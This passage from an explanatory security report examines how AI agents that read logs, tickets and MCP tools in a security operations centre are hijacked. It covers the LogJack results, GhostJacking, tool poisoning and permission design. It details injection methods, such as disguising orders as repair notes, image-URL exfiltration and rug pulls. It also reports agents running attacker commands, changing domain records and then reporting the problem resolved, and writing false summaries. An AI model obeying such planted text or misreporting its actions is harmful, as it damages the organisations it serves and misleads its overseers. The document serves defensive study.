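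The wording of the planted text made a large difference. The model never labelled an attack harmless when the text bluntly ordered it to disregard earlier instructions, but it labelled 68% of the attacks harmless when the text was written as a note from someone senior in the SOC. The model's ordinary error rate can't explain this, since the blunt orders led to no such mistakes, so the false authority must have changed how it weighed the evidence.

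Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log entry, followed by a made-up verdict, succeeded in 96% of cases when the model had only a basic prompt. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. The model almost never explicitly labelled the attack "harmless", so software that checks only for that label would miss nearly all of these failures. Recommendations were harder to manipulate, but in the worst case the model still advised taking no action on 39% of the attacks.

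Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data cut the false labels from 68% to 15%, but it cut successful manipulation of summaries only from 96% to 75%. Summarising was the riskiest task in this experiment, although a SOC may think of it as the safest job to give an agent because the agent doesn't decide anything. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and real logs are messier than artificial ones, so the percentages themselves may not apply to current products.

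### LogJack and harmful commands

Planted instructions are more dangerous when the agent reading them can act. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can then run commands to fix them. It used 42 records built on Amazon's cloud, including application logs, error reports, software build output and records of account activity. Of these, 32 contained a planted command and 10 were harmless controls. The planted commands would have given an account more permissions, stolen data, changed settings, created resources or run an attacker's code. Some records were blatant, while others looked like routine repair notes and cited an invented company procedure.

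The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's test program intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged. He ran eight models under three sets of instructions:

- The active instructions told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems.
- The passive instructions added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
- The encouraging instructions told it that it must use its tools and should carry out a fix as soon as it found one.

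Each model processed every record five times under each set, making 160 trials on the attack records and 50 on the controls.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word (active) | Ran any dangerous command (active) | Ran the planted command word for word (passive) | Ran a dangerous command on a harmless control (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
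| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column of results understates the problem because it counts only planted commands that agents ran word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, and ran the rest. If the test had not intercepted it, the edited command would still have changed a setting on a production system. Gemini's rate for dangerous commands of any kind was 88.1%, against 2% on the controls, which suggests that the planted text influenced it far more often than it ran the planted command word for word.

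Claude Sonnet never ran a planted command as written, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials. It ran none on the harmless control records, so the planted text probably did affect it. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records (18%) as on attack records (15.6%), so much of its risky behaviour may have had nothing to do with the attacks. These comparisons are rough because the harmless records described different incidents.

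Llama ran dangerous commands on nearly half of the harmless records. Some of the harmless records described completed repairs, to test whether the agent would repeat them. An agent that treats every repair note as an instruction is dangerous even without an attacker.

Spotting an attack didn't reliably prevent harm. Opus recognised the planted text in 80% of the active trials and Sonnet in 72%, yet both sometimes ran dangerous commands anyway. How the instructions were disguised also mattered. In five trials of each record, GPT-4o always resisted a blatant one but always obeyed one that cited an invented procedure. Devstral justified one dangerous command by saying that the logs documented the solution.

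The passive instructions worked well for every model except Llama, which still ran 30% of the planted commands. They also stopped all dangerous commands on the controls. The instructions are worth adding because they take little effort to add, but the agent still had the tools and avoided using them only because the model followed the instructions. Shah also didn't check whether the agents' reports were accurate, and an agent that follows the passive instructions could still write a false summary.

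The encouraging instructions usually made the models more likely to comply with the attacker. On the six records designed to run an attacker's code, GPT-4o complied in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 under the active instructions, and Devstral in 19, up from 15. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran the attacker's code under any of the instructions.

Shah worked alone, wrote the planted text himself and judged how well he had disguised it. His tools accepted any command, while many production agents have a short list of permitted actions, so his results are closer to a worst case. He used simple text patterns to identify dangerous commands and didn't check how accurate the patterns were. His margins of error are probably too narrow because he counted five attempts on the same record as five separate attacks.

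He ran the tests in April 2026, when several of the models were already old, and newer models may well do better. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 96% against the older GPT-4o. But the newest models with figures in any of these studies are the two Claude 4.6 models, and a low score against one researcher's fixed list of attacks doesn't show how a model would cope with an attacker who adapts.

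### Why filters missed the planted text

Several companies sell filters that scan text for signs of prompt injection before a model acts on it. Shah passed the contents of all 32 attack records through these filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, the most blatant. An open-source filter from ProtectAI also caught one, but wrongly flagged a harmless control. Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not catch any.

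All the filters detected the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. He concludes that timestamps, severity levels and service names make an instruction look like part of a normal log. The filters were also probably built to find phrases that try to override a model's instructions, and a disguised repair note doesn't contain any.

Pasquini and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method. Their planted text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair, so it read like a diagnosis. It consistently evaded three detection systems, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. When they replaced it with ten standard injection phrases and ran each three times, every attempt failed, and the agent identified the log entries as malicious about half the time. A SOC that tests its agent only with well-known injection phrases could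 therefore overestimate the agent's security.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. A person reviewing the proposal would see correct facts about the company's own system and might conclude from them that the agent had checked the cause.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its AI safety guardrails were outside the scope of its rewards programme. He also filed a report with Microsoft but doesn't mention a reply.

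### GhostJacking: from a blocked request to a stolen domain

At DEF CON in August 2026, researchers at Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, presented a set of attacks they call GhostJacking. The attacks used three popular services: Cloudflare, which filters and carries web traffic; Datadog, which monitors computer systems; and Sentry, which collects software errors.

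The Cloudflare attack starts with a request that the firewall correctly blocks and then logs, including the text the attacker planted in it. An analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent in the demonstration had one MCP connection for reading the logs and another that could change Cloudflare settings. It mistook the planted text for a security scanner's finding and tried to fix the problem by changing the company's domain records, which allowed the attacker to reroute the company's web and email traffic. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

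Tenet's attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. LogJack found that the same model never ran a planted command as written. The two results are compatible because the attacks differed. LogJack used a fixed set of attacks that asked mainly for cloud and system commands, while Tenet asked for a change to domain records and presented it as the fix for a security finding.

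Tenet's text may also have been better suited to the model. In a separate lab test, the researchers had one AI session write attacks against another. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, and the attacking session revised its text until an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek doesn't say whether Tenet developed the Cloudflare text this way. Either way, a single resistance score for a model can be very misleading.

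The Datadog attack relies on a key that a company's website uses to send monitoring data. These keys are often in the website's public code, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them. An outsider can use one to submit a fake urgent error with a suggested fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's program, which sent out the company's cloud credentials.

The Sentry attack also began with a fake error report, submitted through one of nearly 2,400 public identifiers that Tenet found. Sentry's agent, Seer, read the report and included the attacker's fix in its analysis as its own conclusion. A coding agent, Cursor, then queried Sentry about the error through MCP, received Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's program.

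The handover hides where the fix came from. If Cursor had read the raw report, it might have detected that an unknown outsider had supplied the fix. Instead it received the fix as advice from an agent it had reason to trust. The same could happen in a SOC that divides investigations among several agents, as CORTEX does. If one agent summarises the logs and another decides what to do, the summary needs to identify which statements came from attacker-writable fields.

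Tenet had already published a simpler version of the Sentry attack in June. In those tests, agents ran the planted code even when instructed to ignore it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. LogJack's passive instructions succeeded, but they gave the agent a simpler rule, which was never to make changes. An agent told to ignore bad advice has to work out which advice is bad, and the attacker has disguised it.

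The scale of the danger is less certain than some coverage implies. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim appears to be based on the share of them that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A customer is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can act on them. Tenet, which has a product to sell, found 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be vulnerable, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The news reports don't give success rates for the Datadog and Sentry attacks, or the number of attempts behind the 90% figure.

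Tenet told the three companies about the attacks in June and says that everything fixable was fixed before the talk. It also says the companies acknowledge that they can't prevent this general type of attack on their own. Cloudflare, for instance, could hardly stop recording the requests its firewall blocks, because analysts need to see them.

### Instructions in tickets and customer records

A ticket gives an attacker more control than a log entry does. He can write at length instead of fitting his text into a username, and in many companies a new ticket automatically starts an agent. Pasquini and colleagues consider this the ideal route because the attacker chooses both when the agent runs and what it investigates.

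In February 2026, an attacker planted instructions in reports that an agent was reading at Datadog, according to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarizes Datadog's own account. The company keeps some of its software on the code-sharing site GitHub, where members of the public can report problems by opening an issue, which is much like a ticket. An agent running on Claude sorted the new issues. The attacker opened two issues containing instructions to relabel every issue, add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code, and post a message to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Claude identified the attempt as malicious, said so and carried on sorting. This was a real attack on a working system, but a single refusal doesn't show whether Claude would have resisted more carefully worded instructions.

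Researchers had more success with Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records. The software developer Simon Willison describes how planted text made Salesforce's agent leak data about sales leads. The text told the agent to end its answer with an image and put the data in the image's web address, so that loading the image would send the data to whoever owned that address. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but one domain on the list had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and then restricted which sites its agent could link to.

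The Salesforce agent could send the data out just by displaying its answer, so it didn't need permission to change a record or run a command. In the Singapore case, an intruder could try the same attack with a helpdesk ticket filed from the accountant's account. If the agent had already fetched her HR file for the investigation, its contents would be in the same context as the intruder's instructions.

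## What risks come from the servers, credentials and combined permissions?

The intruder's helpdesk ticket could expose the accountant's HR file only because the agent had access to both systems. The agent's connections therefore determine how much damage planted text can do, and they also add other risks. A server can be malicious or have bugs, its password can be stored in a file that many team members can open, and permissions that look harmless separately can together allow data to leave the company.

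### Orders hidden in a tool definition

In tool poisoning, a malicious server's tool description contains instructions for the model, which reads the description when it chooses its tools. If the SOC added a free server that looks up who owns a network address, the tool's description could instruct the model to include details from any open HR record in each lookup. The lookups would still return correct answers, so the analysts would have no reason to suspect anything.

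A poisoned tool can cause harm without running, because its description can change how the model uses another server's tools. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives an example in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

That server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. Security researchers call this a rug pull. An honest supplier can cause a milder version, for example by adding a tool for deleting cases to a server that the SOC approved for reading them. The NSA warns that such changes often take effect without anyone asking the user again.

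Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. If both have a tool called "search_user", the agent may send a query meant for the company's identity system to an outsider's server. The NSA reports that many clients have no way to specify which server's tool to use.

### How often poisoned definitions work

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examines whether frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, protect models from poisoned text or pass it along. In July 2026, the researchers, who work at the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested 45 attacks on 18 models, running each model through 12 frameworks.

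In each test, the agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server. A folder contained a fake secret, and the user asked for something harmless. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 tests with a verdict. In most of the successful attacks, the agent made a tool call that contained the attacker's address or read a file it should not have read. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 255 tests, or 2.8%.

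The lower figure partly reflects the test design. In 1,067 of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received those calls directly, though the calls didn't necessarily contain the secret.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer, as the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

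No framework checked the descriptions, and nine of the twelve had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed by accident:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted.
- smolagents (34.4%) shows tools to the model as program code, which seems to make the planted instructions more effective.

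Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks with similar averages, so a team should test the combination of model and framework it plans to use. The attacks also came from published techniques and didn't adapt to the model, so a low rate may partly mean that the model had seen similar attacks in training. Claude Fable 5's figure leaves out tests in which its provider's filter blocked the request. Counting all of those as failures would raise the figure to 13.5%.

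### Pinned versions, reviewed registries and renewed consent

A company that runs a server itself can pin the version, which means installing one release and updating only after a review. It can't pin a server that the supplier runs, because the supplier can replace the code at any time. But the host application can store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and input format, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. Somebody then reviews the change and either approves it or removes the tool.

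Fingerprints would have detected the WhatsApp switch, but they can't detect a server that was malicious from the first day, or one that keeps its description but starts copying the data it receives. If a product checks for changes only periodically (Palo Alto Networks' product checks every hour), the agent should use the approved copy of the definition between checks.

A listing in a public directory is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company got a malicious test server into 9 of 11 directories. The NSA recommends auditing the code, choosing projects that are still maintained, and keeping an internal registry of approved servers. Within that registry, an organization can prefix each tool's name with its server's name and reject duplicates. Gateway rules should match the server as well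 as the tool. Otherwise, if two servers each offer a tool called "search_user", a rule written to allow one will also allow the other.

Automatic scanning offers limited protection. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that checked tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of the false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately told the model to use a different tool.

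Companies will probably have to arrange these checks themselves for now. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit said the host should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library is supposed to pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, argued that users are supposed to connect only servers they trust.

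### Three bugs in Anthropic's Git server

An honest server can still be dangerous if it has bugs. Anthropic published an MCP server for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. A security agent might use it to find out who changed a firewall rule. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three vulnerabilities in this server:

- An administrator could restrict the server to one code repository, but the server didn't check later requests against that restriction.
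- One tool could turn any folder on the machine into a repository, which made the files in it available to the other Git tools.
- Two tools passed their input to Git without checking it for extra options, so an attacker could overwrite files.

An attacker could exploit these bugs through indirect prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a project's description. Cyata also showed that an attacker could run their own program if the agent was also connected to Anthropic's file server. Someone reviewing the two servers separately could easily miss this.

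Anthropic released updates in September and December 2025 that fixed the bugs, and it removed the tool that created repositories. The fixes only help companies that installed them. A pinned version keeps its bugs until someone updates it, so companies that pin versions need an inventory of their servers and someone who watches for security updates.

### The dispute over locally launched servers

An MCP server can also run on the same machine as the agent. The application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). A configuration entry contains the command that starts the server, and the official developer kits run whatever command is in that entry.

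In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software-security tools, called this a critical flaw in MCP itself. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and the application reports an error only afterwards. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any command on the machine.

OX ran commands on six live platforms this way. It also found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, a tool for building agents, which let people change these settings without logging in. In Windsurf, a code editor, the agent could edit its own configuration file, so text planted on a web page could make it add a command, which then ran without any further action from the user.

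Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX that the issue wasn't a valid vulnerability because changing the file requires "explicit user permission", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic called the design "a secure default" in another reply, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, whose author promotes a rival tool. The Model Context Protocol project similarly states in its security policy that starting a local server means running its code, and that the STDIO connection doesn't restrict what a malicious server can do.

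Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to run commands, and an administrator who types one in has already decided to trust it. But that trust can't be assumed in LangFlow, where a stranger could supply the command, or in Windsurf, where OX says the user never saw the change. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that even a request for approval is of little use if it doesn't make clear that accepting will run a program.

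Those failures are mainly the fault of the products that let outsiders change the configuration. OX's more persuasive complaint is that the developer kits gave no warning. OX suggested requiring developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before their application accepts arbitrary commands. This would take little effort and make the mistake easier to notice.

OX also suggested a list of permitted commands. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had such a list, but OX bypassed it because one of the permitted programs could start other programs. A list in the official kits would have the same weakness unless it also restricted the options passed to each command.

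OX's headline numbers overstate what it measured. It found about 7,000 servers on the public internet, and its figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate. Download counts don't show how many systems are exposed. A SOC can avoid most of the problem by letting only administrators change the configuration, blocking the agent from writing to it, and running local servers in a sandbox that limits what they can reach on the machine.

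### Keys and tokens

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the NSA says many implementations don't check who is calling. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which about 41% had no authentication. If a company's HR server lacks authentication, anyone who can reach it on the network can read whatever the server can.

The server also needs its own access to the HR system. In March 2025, MCP added support for OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access without sharing a password. But many services don't support OAuth, so their MCP servers need an API key, a long-lived password for programs. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that these keys often end up in insecure configuration files, where a thief can find them.

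*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey of 5,205 code repositories by the security company Astrix, found that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% used static keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.

These figures are approximate. A language model produced them by reading each project's README, the introductory file for users, and nobody checked the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the sample was closer to 3,700 than 5,200. The model couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Among the rest, static credentials were about six times as common as OAuth, so the overall pattern is probably right, at least for open-source servers in 2025.

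Astrix sells credential management and released a free tool with the survey. The tool fetches each key from a secure vault when the server starts, which keeps keys out of configuration files. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't make keys expire sooner or limit what they can do.

If every analyst and agent uses the same service account to reach the HR system, the company can't tell from the system's log who requested the accountant's file. It also can't withdraw one person's access without changing the key for everybody.

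Some servers instead accept a token that another system issued and forward it without checking whom it was meant for, a practice called token passthrough. The HR system then can't distinguish the agent from a thief with the same token. MCP's security guidance forbids token passthrough, but the protocol can't prevent it.

A delegated token is safer because it specifies the user, the server that may accept it, the permitted actions and when it expires. For example, one token might let the HR server look up leave dates for a particular analyst for ten minutes. If the HR server needs to query another system, it exchanges the token for a new one instead of forwarding it. A thief could use the token at the HR server until it expired, but not at the ticketing server.

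OAuth doesn't guarantee any of these limits. In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from the chat product Salesloft Drift and used them to read its customers' data. The NSA notes that MCP recommends token expiry and rotation but doesn't require them. The July 2026 rule against reusing credentials with another authorization server helps somewhat. Clients must also register again if their authorization server changes, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog.

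### The junior analyst and the administrator's agent

Suppose a junior analyst is allowed to search logs but not to open HR files or disable accounts. The team's agent uses an administrator account that can do all three. The analyst asks why an accountant signed in from Singapore, and the agent opens the accountant's HR file and answers that she is there for medical treatment.

Without tricking anyone, the analyst has learned something that the HR system would not have shown him directly. The HR server received a valid request from an administrator account and had no way to identify the person behind it. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. It could also have disabled the accountant's account if the analyst had asked.

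A company can prevent this by giving the agent only the permissions of the person using it. Microsoft's triage tools work this way. But a senior administrator's agent could then do everything the administrator can, including deleting logs, which no investigation requires.

The stricter option, the intersection, lets the agent do something only if both the user and the agent have permission. In the table, the company has given the agent permission to search logs, read leave dates and disable accounts. The senior administrator has all of these permissions and others.

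| What happens | Shared administrator account | User's own permissions | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junior analyst asks the agent to disable an account | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| The senior administrator asks for the same | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Planted text tells the senior administrator's agent to delete logs | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Planted text tells the senior administrator's agent to disable a colleague's account | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
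| An alert starts the agent at 02:40 with no user present | Full access | No permissions to borrow | Needs an account of its own |

The intersection is the best of the three for most SOCs, but as the fourth row shows, it can't distinguish the administrator's requests from those caused by planted text, because both use the same permissions. For the 02:40 alert, the company needs a separate account with very few permissions, perhaps only those to search logs and read leave dates.

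The intersection is also harder to set up, because every server has to identify both the user and the agent sending the request. The NSA says MCP has no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, so companies have to build this themselves or buy it.

### Five servers and the routes between them

A team that approves each server separately can still create a dangerous combination. Suppose the agent in the Singapore case has these five connections.

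| Server and permitted use | Attacker-writable text | Private data | Can send or change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM: search logs | Yes, such as attempted usernames | Yes, such as who signed in and where | No |
| Ticketing: read and reply | Yes, such as descriptions | Yes, such as customers' details | Sends replies to whoever opened the ticket |
| HR: read files | Yes, such as reasons for leave | Yes | No |
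| Identity: read and manage accounts | Yes, such as display names | Yes, such as phone numbers | Changes accounts |
| Web lookup: open a page | Yes, the page itself | No | Sends the requested address to the website |

Web lookup may seem like a read tool, but it can send data out in a web address, as in the Salesforce leak.

To steal data, an attacker needs a place to plant text, some private data and a way to send it out. The table lists five, four and two of these respectively, which makes 40 possible combinations. Removing the HR server would leave 24. Removing web lookup and limiting ticket replies to internal notes would leave none, at least for an attacker who can't read those notes. So blocking the ways to send data out is often more effective than removing a sensitive source. It also lets the agent keep the leave records it needs for the investigation.

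Some of the most dangerous routes are:

- **Ticketing alone.** The intruder files a ticket that makes the agent reply with details from other people's tickets. GitHub's MCP server had a similar weakness, according to the NSA: because its access covered all of a user's repositories, an attacker could have private code copied into a public one.
- **SIEM to HR to web lookup.** An outsider plants text through a failed login. The agent reads it, opens the accountant's HR file and sends the contents out in a web address.
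- **Ticketing to identity.** The intruder's ticket makes the agent reset the accountant's second login factor, and he registers his own phone.
- **SIEM to identity.** A planted log entry makes the agent disable an innocent employee's account while the intruder stays signed in.
- **Web lookup to SIEM to ticketing.** The agent checks the intruder's website and finds instructions to post what it knows about him in a ticket reply. He learns how far the investigation has got.

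*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports on a study that tried to quantify the risk of combining servers. The chance of an exploitable set-up was 36% with two servers, 52% with three, over 71% with five and about 92% with ten. These figures are close to what we would expect if each server independently had a slightly more than one-in-five chance of making the set-up exploitable. They are a good reason not to add servers casually, but a company's own risk depends on which servers it connects and what they can do.

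### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Simon Willison, who described the Salesforce leak, named three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data in this way.

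The trifecta is about theft, so it misses other kinds of harm. When planted text makes an agent disable an account or, as in GhostJacking, change a company's domain records, no private data has to leave the company. Four months later, Meta published a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two". Unless a person supervises it or there is some other reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

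- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A security agent almost always has the first two, because logs contain both attackers' text and employees' activity. So in practice, the rule means the agent shouldn't change or send out anything without supervision. Closing an alert should count as a change, even though the agent only edits a status field.

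An agent that follows the rule can still do harm, for example by writing a false summary. Willison also pointed out that combining untrusted input with the ability to change something can be dangerous even without private data. The session limit is also easy to bypass by accident. If one agent copies planted text into a ticket on Monday and another agent with different permissions reads it on Tuesday, each session may follow the rule even though the two together break it.

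Both rules are most useful for finding bad combinations before a team connects a server. They don't cover how to build an agent that needs all three properties. Designs that isolate untrusted text from the tools are meant for that.

### What the NSA says the protocol leaves to implementers

The NSA published its guidance in May 2026 for operators of US national security systems and defence contractors, but most of it applies to any SOC. Its main criticism is that MCP leaves many security decisions to whoever builds or installs the software. These include:

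- whether to check who is calling, and how to connect a request to a particular person;
- which roles may read, create, change or delete records;
- how users approve a server, and whether they have to approve it again after a change;
- when tokens expire and how to revoke them;
- how to keep data from separate tasks apart;
- what to log.

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a tool for public web pages doesn't share an environment with one for HR files. A filter should restrict outgoing traffic to approved destinations, which would block many of the web-lookup routes. Each tool should run in a sandbox, and the next component should treat its output as untrusted. The NSA also advises companies to scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

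The guidance draws on published research and known incidents. It doesn't test its recommendations or rank them by cost, and some are probably weaker than others. For example, it suggests scanning tool output for forbidden keywords, but the filters in Shah's LogJack tests missed nearly all the planted text.

Part of the guidance is also out of date because it refers to the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so the session hijacking that the NSA described no longer applies, but stolen tokens remain a problem.

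The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, and sending these records to the SIEM. Investigators need them to reconstruct what an agent did. But if planted text influenced a tool call, the log may contain that text, and a security agent that searches the SIEM could read it again during a later investigation.

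## Which sources does a decision need?

Each connection a team leaves out gives an attacker fewer routes, but it may also remove the one record that would explain an alert. A source is necessary for a decision if the information it might return would change that decision often enough to justify the source's cost and risk. The accountant's salary isn't necessary for judging the Singapore login, because no salary figure would change whether the alert is dismissed or escalated. Her travel dates may be necessary, depending on a few numbers.

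### What one lookup is worth

The value of information from a source is the expected cost of deciding without it minus the expected cost of deciding with it. Expected cost is the average cost per alert over many alerts.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts about logins from unusual countries, of which 50 (5%) are attacks. Escalating an alert carries a loss of 1 unit, mostly an analyst's time, and missing an attack carries a loss of 100. The travel system shows an approved trip to the country of the login for 60% of the harmless logins and 2% of the attacks.

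Without the travel system, the SOC's better option is to escalate all the alerts, which costs 1,000, or 1 per alert. Dismissing them all costs 5,000 because it misses 50 attacks.

With the travel system, the agent can dismiss an alert when it finds a trip and escalate it otherwise:

1. It finds a trip for 570 harmless logins (60% of 950) and for 1 attack (2% of 50), and dismisses all 571.
2. It escalates the other 429 alerts, which costs 429.
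3. The missed attack costs 100.
4. The total is 529, or 0.529 per alert.

The travel system is therefore worth 1 − 0.529 = 0.471 per alert. The team should connect it only if running the connection, plus an allowance for the risks it adds, costs less than this per alert.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed attack. When the agent finds a trip, the chance of an attack is 1 in 571, so dismissing the alert saves money only if a missed attack costs less than 571 escalations. For an account that controls all the company's cloud servers, a missed attack could easily cost more. If it does, the agent should escalate the login whether or not there is a trip, so it doesn't need the travel record.

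*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to decide when an agent should interrupt a user with a question. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the calculation matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds. It needs realistic probabilities, which *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports are key to getting agents to explore sensibly. A SOC should therefore take the 5% from its own records and give it to the agent, instead of relying on the model's estimate. Neither paper tested security alerts.

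### A false record needs no instructions

Suppose attackers learn that the agent trusts trip records. The intruder has the accountant's password, so he can enter a trip to Singapore in her name, and some companies approve cheap trips automatically. If enough attackers do this, a trip might appear in 50% of attacks instead of 2%.

The agent now dismisses 25 of the 50 attacks, which costs 2,500. It escalates the other 25 attacks and the 380 harmless logins with no recorded trip, which costs 405. The total is 2,905, or 2.905 per alert. This is nearly three times the cost of escalating everything, so trusting the travel system is worse than not having it.

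The rule leads to a greater loss than escalating everything well before that point, once trips appear in about 11.5% of attacks, or 6 of the 50. A team that knew about the forgeries would ignore the trips and lose 1 per alert, so the extra loss comes from relying on the old 2% figure. Past alerts may not reveal the problem, because attackers had little reason to forge trips until an agent started using them to dismiss alerts.

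The forged trip contains only a city, some dates and an approval, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would find nothing. Even a model that never obeys planted instructions would dismiss the alert.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) measured how agents cope with false data of this kind. Their program altered the result of a tool call but left the underlying table unchanged. In one example, the altered result gave the correct revenue figure but the wrong store name. On 118 data-analysis tasks, agents using a GPT model in three frameworks succeeded 92–99% of the time when the tool results were correct. False results lowered these rates by 26 to 39 percentage points.

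Rechecking helped only when the agent got correct data the second time. In a separate test with 24 tasks, agents that had seen false data either started over or reviewed their earlier work, twice per task. With correct data, they succeeded in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When the new data was also false, they failed every time. Most of the other tasks used tiny invented tables and none involved security, so the exact rates may not carry over to a SOC.

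A forged trip is harder to catch than the errors in these tests because it is in the travel system itself. Repeating the query returns the same false trip, so the agent has to check a system that the attacker doesn't control.

### Corroboration from an independent source

Two records corroborate each other only if an attacker can't create or change both by the same means. A leave request and a helpdesk ticket are in different systems, but an intruder who has an accountant's password can file both. A better check is whether the login came from her usual company laptop, which the identity system can verify using a key stored on the device.

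Suppose the usual laptop appears in 80% of harmless logins and 15% of attacks, whether or not there is a trip. These figures are also invented. The table shows the cost per alert under four rules.

| Rule | Trip appears in 2% of attacks | Trip appears in 50% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dismiss if there is a trip | 0.529 | 2.905 |
| Dismiss if it is the usual laptop | 0.983 | 0.983 |
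| Dismiss only if both are true | 0.559 | 0.915 |

Requiring both the trip and the laptop check leads to slightly greater losses than trusting the trip alone when forgeries are rare, but it prevents the large loss when they are common. In this example, the laptop check is of little use on its own. It mainly limits the damage a false trip can do.

This protection fails if the intruder uses malware on the accountant's laptop, because he can then sign in from the right device and enter the trip as well. The team should treat the two records as one source if an attacker could change both by controlling a single account or machine.

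### How to choose the sources

A team can turn these calculations into a procedure, even if it has only rough estimates of the costs:

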